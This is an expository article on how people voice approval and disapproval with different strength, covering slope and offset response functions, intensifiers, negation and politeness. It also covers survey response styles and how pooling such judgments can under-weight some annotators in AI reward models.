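# Differences in how strongly people voice approval and disapproval, and what they do to reward models

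## What does it mean to voice a judgment strongly or mildly?

People can differ in how strongly they voice approval or disapproval even when they feel it equally. Suppose Ana and Ben read the same chatbot answer and like it equally, but Ana calls it "amazing" and Ben calls it "not bad". Linguists study the wording, psychologists study the habits and situations behind it, and survey researchers meet the same problem when two equally contented people give different marks out of ten. AI developers have run into it more recently. They train their systems on large numbers of human judgments of chatbot answers, so it matters whether Ben's "not bad" counts for as much as Ana's "amazing".

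Felt intensity is how good or bad a person finds something. Expressed intensity is how strong the person's words, rating or other response make that judgment look. In *Expression, Nonexpression, and Well-Being*, Kennedy-Moore and Watson (2001) make nearly the same distinction for emotions, separating emotional experience, the subjective sense of feeling something, from emotional expression, the observable behaviour that communicates it. People can express much less than they feel, or much more, so Ana's "amazing" doesn't prove that she was delighted, nor Ben's "not bad" that he was indifferent.

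### Slope and offset

A response function is the rule by which a person turns felt intensity into a response. In the simplest case it is a straight line:

s = a·u + b

Here u is felt intensity (zero for indifference, negative for dislike) and s is the response. The slope, a, is how much the response changes per unit of felt intensity, and a low slope means the person voices judgments mildly. The offset, b, is how far all of the person's responses are shifted toward generosity or harshness.

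Suppose Ana, Ben and a third reader, Carla, score three answers from 0 to 100, and all share the same opinion of each answer. Ana has a slope of 10 and an offset of 50. Carla differs from Ana only in her offset, which is 40, and Ben differs from Ana only in his slope, which is 4.

| | Bad answer (u = −3) | Fairly good answer (u = 2) | Very good answer (u = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (a = 10, b = 50) | 20 | 70 | 90 |
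| Carla (a = 10, b = 40) | 10 | 60 | 80 |
| Ben (a = 4, b = 50) | 38 | 58 | 66 |

Carla's lower offset reduces all her scores by ten points without changing the distances between them. Ben's low slope puts his scores closer together, with 8 points between the fairly good answer and the very good one, compared with Ana's 20. It also makes him seem more generous than Ana about the bad answer and harsher about the good ones, so neither word describes him overall. Subtracting each person's average score would make Carla's scores match Ana's, but Ben's would still be closer together than Ana's.

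Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, use the same two numbers for surveys of happiness, where one person's 70 may correspond to another person's 80. They call the offset a "shifter" and the slope a "stretcher". Older research on response styles roughly fits this scheme. Acquiescence, a tendency to agree or to rate high whatever the question, acts like a high offset. Extreme response style, a tendency to choose the end points of a scale whatever the question, acts like a steep slope. Rossi, Gilula and Allenby (2001), in *Overcoming scale usage heterogeneity*, describe respondents who use only the middle of a scale, or only its upper or lower end. Scale heterogeneity is the general term for differences between people in slope, offset or both.

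Treating the step from inner state to answer as a straight line is a convenience. Benjamin and colleagues assume only that one person's answers are a linear function of another's, and they note that the step itself may be curved. For example, everyone might bunch their answers near the top in the same way. A straight line doesn't work on a scale with few steps, since nobody can answer 3.6 out of 5. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) studies ratings of how harmful an AI output is and uses probabilities instead. For each step of the scale, its response function gives the chance that a rater goes at least that high, and this chance cannot fall as perceived severity rises. The model also puts a perception function before the response function, because two raters may see different amounts of harm in the same text.

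A worse difficulty is that nobody observes u. Ben's scores of 38, 58 and 66 fit a slope of 4 with feelings of −3, 2 and 4 just as well as a slope of 10 with feelings of −1.2, 0.8 and 1.6. A reserved man with strong opinions would give the same scores as a plain-spoken man with mild ones, and we could not tell them apart even with three hundred more scores of the same kind.

Estimating a slope therefore requires an observable substitute for u. Benjamin and colleagues compare each respondent with the average respondent. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, uses the quality that a shared model predicts for each AI output, and fits a slope and an offset to each person's scores. Raj's slope is low for someone who voices judgments mildly, but also for someone who disagrees with the model about what is good.

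### Why a response comes out mild

A mild response can come from a mild opinion, a muted habit of expression, or a social reason to hold back. Kennedy-Moore and Watson's account of emotion shows where each of these can enter. They imagine a woman, Marla, who finds a letter revealing her husband's affair. She reacts, notices the reaction, names it, judges it acceptable, and judges that the setting allows her to show it. Expression can fail at any of these five steps. Marla would look equally composed to a visitor if she hardly reacted because the marriage was already failing, if she believed that people in good marriages do not get angry with each other, or if she expected her mother-in-law at the door any minute.

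Failing to notice a feeling and failing to name it fit less neatly among the three causes. They probably matter little for judgments of chatbot answers. However, a reader who senses that something is wrong with an answer but can't say what will write a comment with little detail, which is hard to distinguish from one by someone who is habitually reserved.

On the line, a mild opinion is a u close to zero, and a muted habit is a low slope that stays with the person across occasions. Some evidence suggests that such habits exist and that a single slope per person may be too simple. In *The dissociation of emotion expression from emotion experience*, Gross and colleagues (2000) compared what people felt with how they behaved, first using peer ratings and then by coding behaviour during films that caused amusement or sadness. Negative feeling showed in behaviour only among people with an expressive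 disposition, while positive feeling also showed among less expressive people. If wording works the same way, a reserved person's criticism would reveal less of what they feel than their praise does. But the studies measured expressive behaviour rather than choice of words, so this is suggestive at best.

When people hold back for social reasons, their response function depends on the audience. *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) models a speaker, Ann, whose friend Bob has recited a poem and wants to know how good it was. Ann wants to inform Bob, to make him feel good, and to come across as someone who cares about both. The model gives each goal a weight and subtracts a small penalty for longer phrases, and Ann tends to choose the wordings with the highest total score. When the poem is terrible, the words that would inform Bob wouldn't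 please him, so an indirect phrase such as "not bad" becomes more attractive. Bob then can't tell whether Ann is being honest about a decent poem or nice about a poor one.

Ann's politeness makes a low opinion sound better than it is, but politeness can also make a high opinion sound lower. *The alignment model of indirect communication* (Achimova, Franke and Butz, 2025) describes a speaker who is thrilled by an election result but does not know what her listener thinks of it. Calling the result "interesting" rather than "amazing" makes it easier for her to back away from her opinion if the listener turns out to be dismayed. So a lukewarm phrase may overstate or understate the speaker's opinion, and a rule that always infers more enthusiasm than the phrase expresses would be wrong about people like Ann.

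In numerical data, Ann's kind of tact is also easy to mistake for a habit. It raises the scores of bad poems and leaves those of good poems unchanged, so a line fitted to the scores has a lower slope and a higher offset. People presumably feel less need to be tactful with a chatbot than with a friend, though some tact may remain because manners are hard to drop and somebody still reads what they write.

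### From judgments to a reward model

Annotators judge AI outputs for developers, who use the judgments for training or evaluation. An annotator reads a prompt (what a user typed) with one or more outputs, then records a judgment. Some annotators apply detailed guidelines and answer only "safe" or "unsafe"; others give their own view on a scale, which leaves far more room for personal style. People make these judgments under instructions, in a cultural context and under time pressure, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, and reasonable annotators may disagree. Even careful judgments are therefore not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are.

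The most common form of feedback is a choice between two outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgments of chatbots. Someone asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred that answer. A record of the choice alone contains the question, the preferred answer and the rejected one, but not whether the annotator thought the Ramaphosa answer was slightly or vastly better.

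A graded preference adds that information. An earlier work with the same title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes five- and eight-step scales that run from preferring one output to preferring the other; an even number of steps rules out ties. Annotators can also score each output separately. PRISM includes such scores, from 0 to 100, alongside the choices, and Raj fits slopes and offsets to them. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), which concerns simulated robots and not chatbots, let annotators choose their own rating scale and extend it when they saw behaviour outside its range. It warns against comparing the raw numbers between people. Written remarks are the freest format and the only one in which annotators can write "not bad" or "amazing".

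Projects also combine formats. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) had three to five annotators compare each pair of AI outputs, record how strongly they preferred one, and justify their preference in one or two sentences. It then kept the three annotations that agreed most closely in strength. This is a sensible guard against careless work, but it could also remove annotations from someone who agrees with the others about which output is better but habitually expresses preferences more mildly or more strongly than they do.

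A reward model is a model trained on such judgments to give any AI output a single score. Developers often build one from an existing language model by removing its final layer and attaching a part that puts out one number, the reward. They then adjust it until differences in reward predict the annotators' choices. The standard link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

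If output A has a reward of 2 and output B has a reward of 1, the probability that an annotator chooses A is about 0.73. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same probability because the difference is still 1. We can learn only differences in reward from annotators' choices, as Liu and colleagues explain, so the overall level of the rewards is arbitrary.

Training uses the formula in reverse, inferring the difference in reward from annotators' choices. If 73 of 100 annotators choose A, the best-fitting difference is about 1; if 95 choose A, it is about 2.9. The inferred strength of a preference thus depends on how lopsided the choices are, not on how strongly anyone words a judgment. A 73–27 split gives the same difference whether all 100 people lean towards A but sometimes waver, or 73 are certain of A and 27 are equally certain of B. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats a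 reward model as a proxy, not an absolute measuring device, and adds that the formula does not imply that human values are single numbers.

The reward then guides further training of the chatbot, which makes high-reward outputs more probable while a penalty keeps the chatbot close to its earlier behaviour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the ideal result, in which the new probability of an output is proportional to its old probability times e^(β·r), where r is the reward and β sets how strongly the reward changes the probabilities. With β at 4, a reward difference of 0.5 between two outputs multiplies the odds of the better-scored one over the other by about 7.4. Small errors in the reward can therefore greatly change what the chatbot writes.

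Developers usually pool annotators' judgments, fitting one reward model to all of them without regard to who gave which. Pooling makes sense if annotators are interchangeable and their disagreements are errors around a shared right answer. Halpern and colleagues argue that when people want different things, fitting the model is no longer just estimation, because it also settles whose wishes prevail. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares this to a hidden social welfare function, an unstated rule for trading off one person's good against another's.

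Ana and Ben can now stand for two groups of equal size. Under-weighting occurs when one group's judgments move the learned reward less than those of an equally large group that feels as strongly. Pooling can allow this because it discards the names, so no one can notice that one group's responses follow a flatter line. If a developer averaged raw scores, a group with Ana's slope would move the average two and a half times as much as a group with Ben's slope that felt as strongly. Other formats treat slope differently, and a choice between two outputs hides the offset entirely.

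The definition compares people who feel equally strongly, but it is hard to check whether they do. If a group writes mildly because it cares less about the answers, its smaller effect on the reward does not mean it is under-weighted, and stretching its scores to match other groups' would give it too much influence. Putting people on a common scale does not remove this difficulty. Benjamin and colleagues call their adjusted happiness scores "common-scale" rather than "true" because "true" would imply a moral standing that the scores could have only under further philosophical assumptions.

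## How do words convey how good or bad something is?

When Ana writes "amazing" and Ben writes "not bad", a reader can judge how much each of them liked the answer only from their words. Psychologists began assigning numbers to such words in the 1940s. Linguists have since studied what a hearer infers from the speaker's choice of one phrase over another, which those numbers leave out.

### The strength of single words

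In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood developed the semantic differential, a method for measuring what a word suggests to people. Participants rate a word such as "quicksand" on scales between opposite adjectives, for example clean–dirty, fast–slow and serious–humorous. Osgood found three dimensions underlying the ratings: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Evaluation accounted for most of the variation, so people's ratings on all sorts of scales depended heavily on whether they found the thing good or bad.

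Hersh and Caramazza (1976), in *A Fuzzy Set Approach to Modifiers and Vagueness in Natural Language*, doubted that such ratings capture the whole meaning of a word. People can place "moon" somewhere between kind and cruel, but this tells us little about what a moon is. The objection is weaker for words like "good" or "dull", which express little besides an evaluation.

Mosier had already studied evaluative words directly in 1941. He asked people to place adjectives such as "unsatisfactory" and "excellent" on a line from unfavourable through neutral to favourable. Each adjective had a typical position, and people's ratings scattered around it in a bell curve. Mosier described the meaning of a word as a sum:

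M = x + i + c

Here x is the part of the meaning that stays the same for everyone, i is the variation due to the individual, and c is the variation due to the context. If i is the same for every word a person uses, the sum can represent a personal offset but not a low slope like Ben's, which would require i to be positive for his words of praise and negative for his words of criticism.

Assigning each word a single position is also too precise. Hersh and Caramazza argue that the spread around the average is part of a word's meaning, not just measurement noise. They showed people squares of different sizes and asked whether phrases such as "very small" and "sort of large" applied. Agreement faded gradually as the squares changed size. Their analysis of individual participants also showed that one read the phrases more idiomatically than the rest. If "good" works like "large", even someone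 who knew Ana's vocabulary perfectly could infer only a range of felt intensity from a single "good".

### Intensifiers as multipliers

An intensifier is a word that strengthens another, such as "very" or "absolutely". Mosier found that adding one moved an adjective away from neutral, towards whichever end it was already on. Cliff (1955), in *The Relation of Adverb-Adjective Word Combinations to Their Components*, looked for an exact law behind this movement, and in 1959 he published the version that researchers still cite:

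rating of the phrase = c·s + K

The adjective's strength, s, is measured from neutral, so it is positive for "good" and negative for "bad". The adverb's multiplier is c, and K is whatever number represents neutral on the rating scale.

Suppose people rate phrases from 1 to 11, with a neutral point, K, of 6. "Good" has a strength of 2, "bad" has a strength of −2, and "very" multiplies strength by 1.25 (all three figures are invented). "Very good" is then rated 1.25 × 2 + 6 = 8.5, half a point above "good", and "very bad" is rated 3.5, half a point below "bad". An adverb with a multiplier below 1 weakens the adjective. If "slightly" multiplies by 0.5, "slightly bad" is rated 5. The multiplier applies to the adjective's strength, before K is added. Multiplying the rating of "bad", which is 4, by 1.25 would give 5 and wrongly make "very bad" milder than "bad".

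Cliff had people rate every combination of 10 adverbs and 15 adjectives, including "extremely lovable". According to Hersh and Caramazza, the formula predicted the ratings extremely well, except that K varied slightly from adjective to adjective. The formula also explains why "unusually average" sounds odd. "Average" has a strength of about zero, so multiplying it changes nothing. The formula may have fit well partly because of how the words were chosen. In the 1955 memorandum, Cliff proposed using the formula itself to decide which words belonged to the class it described. In *Adverb-Adjective Combination in Overseas Groups* (1960), Cliff applied the method abroad and cautiously concluded that it might help in comparing languages.

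An adverb stretches or shrinks an adjective's distance from neutral, roughly as a slope does to a feeling. A person who often adds "extremely" where others would add nothing has a steeper slope in words, if their feelings are the same.

Linguists disagree about where the multiplier comes from. Nouwen's *The semantics and probabilistic pragmatics of deadjectival intensifiers* (2024) describes a common view that an intensifier raises the threshold something must meet. If "tall" requires a certain height, "terribly tall" requires that height plus some extra amount. Bennett and Goodman (2018) proposed that words like "terribly" have no meaning of their own when used as intensifiers. They argue that the hearer notices the speaker made the effort to add a word and infers that "tall" alone would not have been enough. Nouwen contrasts this proposal with the reading of "Cliff's law" in which the multiplier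 is the adverb's meaning.

Nouwen's own evidence is against an explanation based on effort alone. Intensifiers that come from negative words, such as "terribly" and "horribly", tend to express a high degree, while those from positive words, such as "pretty" and "fairly", tend to express a moderate one. Dutch and German show the same pattern. Nouwen argues that people usually dislike extremes and like moderation (a nice day is warm but not too warm), so negative words became associated with the far ends of scales. "Terribly" has since lost its negative sense, as in "terribly tasty" soup, but it still expresses a high degree. To support the pattern, Nouwen asked 61 people what temperature they imagined when somebody called a spring day in New York "horribly warm", "pretty warm" and so on. He calls the pattern only a tendency, and he allows that swearwords may intensify because they are so conspicuous.

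The dispute affects how to interpret Ana's words. If an intensifier works partly because it is conspicuous, it should have less effect when the speaker uses it all the time. A hearer who knows that Ana calls every other thing "absolutely amazing" has little reason to think she meant something special by it this time.

### "Not good" and "not bad"

"Not good" means nearly the same as "bad", but "not bad" does not mean "good", so "not" does not work like an adverb with a multiplier of −1. In 1999 Colston reported four experiments on this asymmetry, with 104 participants in all. When people expected something to turn out well, they took "It's not exciting" to be as negative as "It's boring", but they did not take "It's not boring" to be as positive as "It's exciting". When they expected it to turn out badly, the asymmetry did not appear.

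Jeong, Potts and Degen, in *Is the asymmetry in negative strengthening the result of adjectival polarity*, measured the gap with 231 native speakers of English. Participants read a remark such as "Her driving wasn't fast" and moved a slider to show what they thought the driving was like. The remarks used the opposites good and bad, big and small, long and short, and fast and slow. The table gives the averages across all four pairs in ordinary contexts, calculated from the statistical model the researchers fitted, on a scale from 0 (the negative end of the slider) to 1 (the positive end).

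| Wording | Position on the slider |
|---|---|
| "was bad" (or small, short, slow) | 0.18 |
| "wasn't good" (or big, long, fast) | 0.21 |
| "wasn't bad" (or small, short, slow) | 0.71 |
| "was good" (or big, long, fast) | 0.87 |

On average, "wasn't good" means almost the same as "was bad". "Wasn't bad" falls well short of "was good" but is still far above the middle of the scale. If these averages hold for judgments of quality in particular, someone who read "not bad" as lukewarm would be wrong more often than someone who read it as moderately good.

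Other studies found a weaker effect or none. Fraenkel and Schul (2008), in *The meaning of negated adjectives*, asked Hebrew speakers to rate how close pairs of sentences were in meaning, from 0 (entirely different) to 20 (identical). Pairs like "not hot" and "cold" averaged 11.26, and pairs like "not cold" and "hot" averaged 10.26. This one-point difference is small, and even the closer pairs were far from identical. Only opposites with nothing between them, such as "not alive" and "dead", came close to identical, at about 17. One study by Rachel Giora's group found no asymmetry at all. Mazzarella and Gotzner (2021), in *The polarity asymmetry of negative strengthening*, suspect its design, because participants rated "ugly" and "not pretty" side by side on one scale and may have felt they should give different answers.

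Giora, Balaban and colleagues (2004), in *Negation as positivity in disguise*, suggest that "not" softens a word instead of reversing it because the negated word stays active in the hearer's mind and affects how the phrase is understood. They had 36 students read sentences such as "This instrument is not sharp" and then decide quickly whether a string of letters was a word. Students recognised "piercing" in 393 milliseconds and an unrelated word in 430, exactly as they did after "This instrument is sharp". After "This instrument is blunt", the difference nearly disappeared. The evidence is modest, since the effect was statistically reliable across students but not across sentences. If the explanation is right, "not bad" is weaker praise than "good" because the hearer still has "bad" partly in mind.

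Negation affects strong adjectives differently. "She's not happy" suggests that she is unhappy, but "She's not ecstatic" does not suggest that she is miserable. An annotator who calls an answer "not amazing" may still think it decent, while one who calls it "not good" probably thinks it bad. Multiplying every adjective's score by the same number therefore cannot capture the effect of "not".

Speakers can also use the gap between "not bad" and "good" on purpose. Litotes, or understatement by denying the opposite, varies widely in force. Tessler and Franke (2020) observe that a person who is "not unhappy" is probably not entirely happy. Yet "not bad" can also mean "excellent". Mazzarella and Gotzner take an example from the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, in which a speaker tells a woman's rival that the woman is "not bad". Open praise would be awkward in front of the rival,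 so the rival can infer that the speaker thinks very highly of the woman. Stress on a separate "not" can also change how people take the phrase, so Jeong and colleagues used "wasn't" throughout. In writing, the reader has to guess the stress.

### Hedges on strength and hedges on certainty

A hedge weakens either a statement or the speaker's commitment to it. "It is a bit dull" weakens the statement by lowering the degree of dullness. "I think it is dull" leaves the degree unchanged but expresses less certainty, which makes the speaker less answerable for the claim.

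A reader who treats "I think" as softening a complaint in the same way as "slightly" can underestimate how serious a fault the annotator has in mind. Suppose one annotator writes that a chatbot's medical answer gives "a slightly wrong dose", and another writes "I think the dose is wrong". Say a slightly wrong dose has a felt intensity of −1, a badly wrong one −5 and a correct one zero. If the second annotator is 70 per cent sure the dose is badly wrong and otherwise believes it is correct, the average intensity is 0.7 × −5 = −3.5, which is 3.5 times that of the first remark.

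In matters of taste, a certainty hedge such as "I think" rarely expresses doubt, because people usually know whether something bored them. "I think it is dull" more often marks the judgment as the speaker's own and leaves others free to disagree. Mazzarella and Gotzner note that speakers also protect their reputation as reliable sources by not committing themselves too firmly. A careful person may therefore hedge a strong and settled opinion.

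Some words that soften a judgment work for criticism but mostly not for praise. Nouwen points out that "a bit" needs a scale with a bottom end, so a rod can be "a bit bent" but hardly "a bit straight". Evaluation in English seems to follow a similar pattern, since "a bit dull" is ordinary and "a bit good" is odd.

### Politeness theory

Brown and Levinson's theory (1987) is the most influential account of why people soften what they say. Its central idea, taken from the sociologist Erving Goffman, is face, the public self-image that a person wants to keep up. Face includes the wish for other people's approval and the wish to be free from imposition. Some acts threaten face, and criticism is a clear example because the hearer learns that the speaker disapproves.

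According to the theory, a speaker with a criticism wants to get it across, to do so quickly or urgently, and to protect the hearer's face. The speaker will try to reduce the threat to the hearer's face unless urgency matters more. How hard the speaker tries depends on the sum of the social distance between the two people, the hearer's power over the speaker, and how serious the criticism is in their culture. As this sum rises, the speaker moves from plain criticism to softened criticism, then to hints the speaker can deny, and finally to silence.

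This offers an explanation for the asymmetry between "not good" and "not bad". A speaker who thinks a talk was bad has a social reason to avoid the word "bad". The hearer knows this and so takes "not good" to mean "bad". A speaker usually has no reason to avoid calling a good talk "good", so a hearer who is told it was "not bad" concludes that "good" would have been too strong.

Mazzarella and Gotzner tested whether face explains the asymmetry by using unusual situations in which the normally negative word was the welcome one. If face were responsible, the asymmetry should have reversed. It didn't, so they concluded that the asymmetry comes from the adjectives themselves. Jeong and colleagues doubted that the situations worked as intended. In one, a gambling addict wants to go to a casino but finds it closed. A friend then says either "You are not lucky" or "You are not unlucky", and it is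 unclear which remark is the good news.

In their own experiment, Jeong and colleagues told participants what the speaker wanted, such as slow driving, and checked that they had understood. In ordinary contexts, adding "not" moved the rating of a positive adjective by 0.66 of the slider and that of a negative one by 0.53. When the speaker wanted what the negative adjective described, both figures were roughly 0.58. The difference disappeared but did not reverse, which suggests that face and the adjectives themselves both contribute to it. Given the checks, this seems the better-supported conclusion, although "slow" may still be slightly unflattering to a driver even when a carsick passenger wants to go slowly.

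### A model of a tactful speaker

Politeness theory lists the considerations a speaker weighs but does not predict how often anyone will choose a particular phrase. Yoon and colleagues expressed this weighing as a calculation, using the example of Ann, who has to tell Bob what she thought of his poem.

The model builds up in steps. At the bottom is a hearer who takes words literally. For this hearer "good" fits a poem worth two or three hearts out of three, and "not terrible" fits the same poems and, less well, a poem worth one. Next comes a speaker who picks words for the literal hearer, balancing honesty and kindness. Then comes a shrewder hearer, Bob, who reasons backwards from the speaker's words to the quality of the poem and the speaker's motives. "Terrible" is easy for him to interpret, since hardly anyone would say it out of kindness. "Amazing" is harder, because it could come from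 an excellent poem or from a kind friend. At the top is Ann, who anticipates Bob's reasoning and scores each phrase w as follows:

U = ω_inf·ln P(s | w) + ω_soc·E[V | w] + ω_pres·ln P(φ | w) − C(w)

The first three terms represent Ann's goals of informing Bob, pleasing him and making the right impression, each with its own weight ω. P(s | w) is the probability Bob assigns to the poem's true quality, s, after hearing the phrase, w, and E[V | w] is the number of hearts he then expects. φ is the mixture of honesty and kindness that Ann wants Bob to see in her, and P(φ | w) is the probability he assigns to it. C(w) is the penalty for longer phrases.

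In this example, a poem is worth no hearts. The table uses the weights Yoon and colleagues estimated for speakers who want to be both informative and kind (0.36, 0.11 and 0.54). Bob's reactions and the penalty of 0.3 for the extra word are invented.

| | "Terrible" | "Not terrible" | "Amazing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability Bob gives to no hearts | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Hearts Bob expects | 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
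| Probability Bob gives to Ann's being both honest and kind | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Informing | −0.08 | −0.68 | −0.83 |
| Pleasing | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Making the right impression | −1.62 | −0.37 | −1.02 |
| Cost of the extra word | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Total | −1.67 | −1.20 | −1.60 |

"Not terrible" has the highest total because Bob can tell from it that Ann was trying to be both informative and pleasing, even though it is neither the most informative phrase nor the most pleasing. Without the row for the right impression, the totals would be −0.05, −0.83 and −0.58, and Ann would say "terrible".

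Yoon and colleagues tested the model on 202 people in the United States. Each read twelve short scenes in which Ann's true opinion ranged from zero to three hearts and she wanted to be informative, kind, or both. Participants then chose what Ann would say, combining "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". The scenes did not mention making an impression. When Ann wanted to be both informative and kind, participants chose more negated phrases for worse poems, and this tendency was stronger than when she had only one aim. For a poem worth zero hearts, they favoured "not terrible" and "not bad".

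Only the model with all three goals reproduced this preference. However, Achimova and colleagues describe simpler politeness models in which "not bad" can be the best compromise between two goals, being informative and pleasing the listener. In Yoon and colleagues' comparison, a model with those two goals accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in people's choices, and the full model accounted for 97 per cent. A model that left out kindness but kept the goals of informing and making a good impression reached 96 per cent. A statistical comparison that penalises needless flexibility still favoured the full model by a factor of at least 50,000.

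The experiment shows what people think a tactful person would say, given eight phrases and a stated aim, not what they would write about an actual poem with the whole of English to choose from. Instructions to be frank apparently do not remove the concern with how one comes across. When Ann's stated aim was only to be informative, the estimated weight on impression was still 0.62, against 0.36 on informing. The two weights are not in comparable units, so they don't mean that Ann cares nearly twice as much about her image as about the truth.

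### Is politeness the same everywhere?

Brown and Levinson presented their account as universal, but critics have objected that it generalises a Western picture of individuals calculating how to protect one another's feelings. The linguist Sachiko Ide argued in 1989 that politeness in Japanese consists largely of observing social norms. A Japanese speaker has to choose between plainer and politer verb forms even to say what day of the week it is, which threatens nobody's face. The choice reflects the relationship between the speakers and is nearly obligatory, so it is hard to describe as a strategy for softening a threat.

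The usual reply is that only the framework is universal. People everywhere have face and take it into account, but societies differ in what they find threatening and in how much weight they give to distance and power. Yoon and colleagues similarly suggest that the weights in their model, and the value V that hearers place on each outcome, could vary between cultures. They imagine a group that grows increasingly harsh because its members all want to look honest and blunt criticism is the best way to do so.

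The reply saves the theory but makes it hard to test. If the weights can take any value, the theory fits almost any pattern of politeness until somebody measures them independently. The reply also largely fails to answer Ide's example, since a verb form that speakers must use whatever they are talking about doesn't soften anything in particular. The objection also matters for interpreting mild remarks. Where mild wording is a norm, people who share the norm will allow for it without thinking, while outsiders will mistake it for lack of enthusiasm. Neither side of this debate settles the empirical question of how much languages and countries differ in hedging.

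### What the hearer has to know

In the model, Bob has to work out from one phrase both how good the poem was and what sort of speaker he is dealing with. Suppose he hears "not bad" from someone who could be Ann, Ben or a blunt critic. The table gives invented figures for how often each would call a poem "not bad", depending on how many hearts they think it deserves. Poems of all four qualities are equally common.

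| | No hearts | One heart | Two hearts | Three hearts | Average quality when they say "not bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt critic | 0% | 10% | 40% | 10% | 2.0 |
| Ann, who is tactful | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0.8 |
| Ben, who understates | 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% | 2.6 |

The phrase "not bad" is quite informative if Bob knows who is speaking. Otherwise, his best estimate is about 1.8 hearts, which is one heart too high for Ann and nearly one too low for Ben. A better definition wouldn't help him, because all three speakers know what the phrase literally means and differ only in when they say it.

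Friends learn from experience how strongly a person means their words. Someone who has heard Ben call several films "not bad" and then seen him watch each of them three times can tell that the phrase is high praise from him. A stranger who reads a single remark from Ben can't tell this, and neither can someone who reads thousands of remarks without knowing which are his.

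## How much do people and countries differ in their use of rating scales?

People use the same rating scale differently, and national averages differ too. Giving everyone the same few steps therefore doesn't fully solve the problem of the stranger who reads "not bad". For more than half a century, survey researchers have studied how people use rating scales, mostly with questionnaires in which people say how much they agree with a statement.

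### Measuring the habit

The traditional measure of extreme response style is the share of a person's answers at the end points of the scale. The individual standard deviation instead measures how widely a person's answers spread around their own average. The simplest measure of acquiescence is the share of statements a person agrees with.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Dora feel the same about six statements, with felt intensities of −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. Each answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), picking the step nearest the value their response function gives. On this shorter scale, Ana has a slope of 0.8 and an offset of 3, Ben has a slope of 0.4 and an offset of 3, and Dora has a slope of 0.4 and an offset of 4.4.

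| | Answers | End-point share | Standard deviation | Share that agree (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 | 67% | 1.7 | 50% |
| Ben | 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 0% | 0.8 | 33% |
| Dora | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 50% | 0.7 | 83% |

Dora has the same slope as Ben, but her end-point share is close to Ana's because her high offset pushes her answers up against the top of the scale. The standard deviation correctly groups her with Ben, but it would be zero for someone who answered 5 to everything, even though all of those answers are extreme.

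Because nobody observes u, a high score on either measure could also come from strong opinions. Researchers therefore prefer to ask many questions on unrelated subjects, since few people feel strongly about everything. Greenleaf (1992), in *Measuring Extreme Response Style*, adds that each question should draw end-point answers from about the same share of people.

Peterson, Rhi-Perez and Albaum compared five measures in *A Cross-National Comparison of Extreme Response Style Measures*, using answers from 6,146 people in 36 countries. The traditional measure, which counts answers at the ends of the scale, was slightly more consistent and slightly better at telling people apart than the other four, which included the standard deviation. Most of the findings below use that count, so some of the people classed as extreme will be more like Dora than Ana.

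Acquiescence is harder to measure, because somebody who agrees with a statement may simply believe it. Researchers can include pairs of statements that contradict each other and see who agrees with both. They can also count only "agree" and not "strongly agree", so that the measure does not pick up extreme responding as well. *Agreement answer scale design for multilingual surveys* (Villar, 2009) tried four ways of counting and found correlations between them from 0.41 to 0.90. Two studies of acquiescence may therefore measure rather different things.

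### How long it lasts

Weijters, Geuens and Schillewaert (2010), in *The stability of individual response styles*, gave the same people two online questionnaires a year apart, with no questions in common. People's response styles had an important stable component, and demographics explained only a small part of it. *The Stability of Extreme Response Style and Acquiescence Over 8 Years* (2016) used a German panel study and drew its questions at random from a large pool. On average, a lasting personal tendency accounted for between 49 and 59 per cent of the variation in people's response styles at any one time, and the rest was specific to the occasion.

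How readily someone picks the ends of a scale also depends partly on the subject. *Is extreme response style domain specific?* compared answers to questions about consumer behaviour, personal relationships and politics, and found this in all four of its samples. A slope estimated from someone's answers about politics may therefore be wrong for their ratings of chatbot answers, since rating a chatbot is not very similar to answering questions on any of those three subjects.

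Extreme responding carries over between question formats better than acquiescence does. In *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*, Smith, Vignoles and colleagues surveyed 7,122 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations. Participants rated how much they agreed with statements and how much they resembled people described in short portraits. Those who used the end points in one format tended to use them in the other. Acquiescence in one format was only weakly related to acquiescence in the other, and people who saw themselves as different from others agreed less with the statements but found more of the portraits similar to themselves. This makes it doubtful that a single offset describes a person across tasks.

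### Age, education and personality

Batchelor and Miao's *Extreme Response Style* (2016) is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies' results. It relates extreme responding to age, gender, education, race, intelligence and acquiescence, and to the number of questions and scale points. The relationship with age was not linear.

Studies disagree about whether older people give more extreme answers. Meisenberg and Williams (2008), in *Are acquiescent and extreme response styles related to low intelligence and education?*, found in the World Values Survey that older people gave more extreme and more acquiescent answers. Smith and colleagues found no consistent relationship between age and extreme answers. If the tendency to give extreme answers falls over one part of life and rises over another, a study's result will depend on the ages of its participants, which would help to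 explain the disagreement.

In *Different styles, different times*, Henninger and Plieninger (2020) summarize earlier research and conclude that education, occupational status and intelligence seem to reduce extreme responding, while the effects of gender and age are inconsistent.

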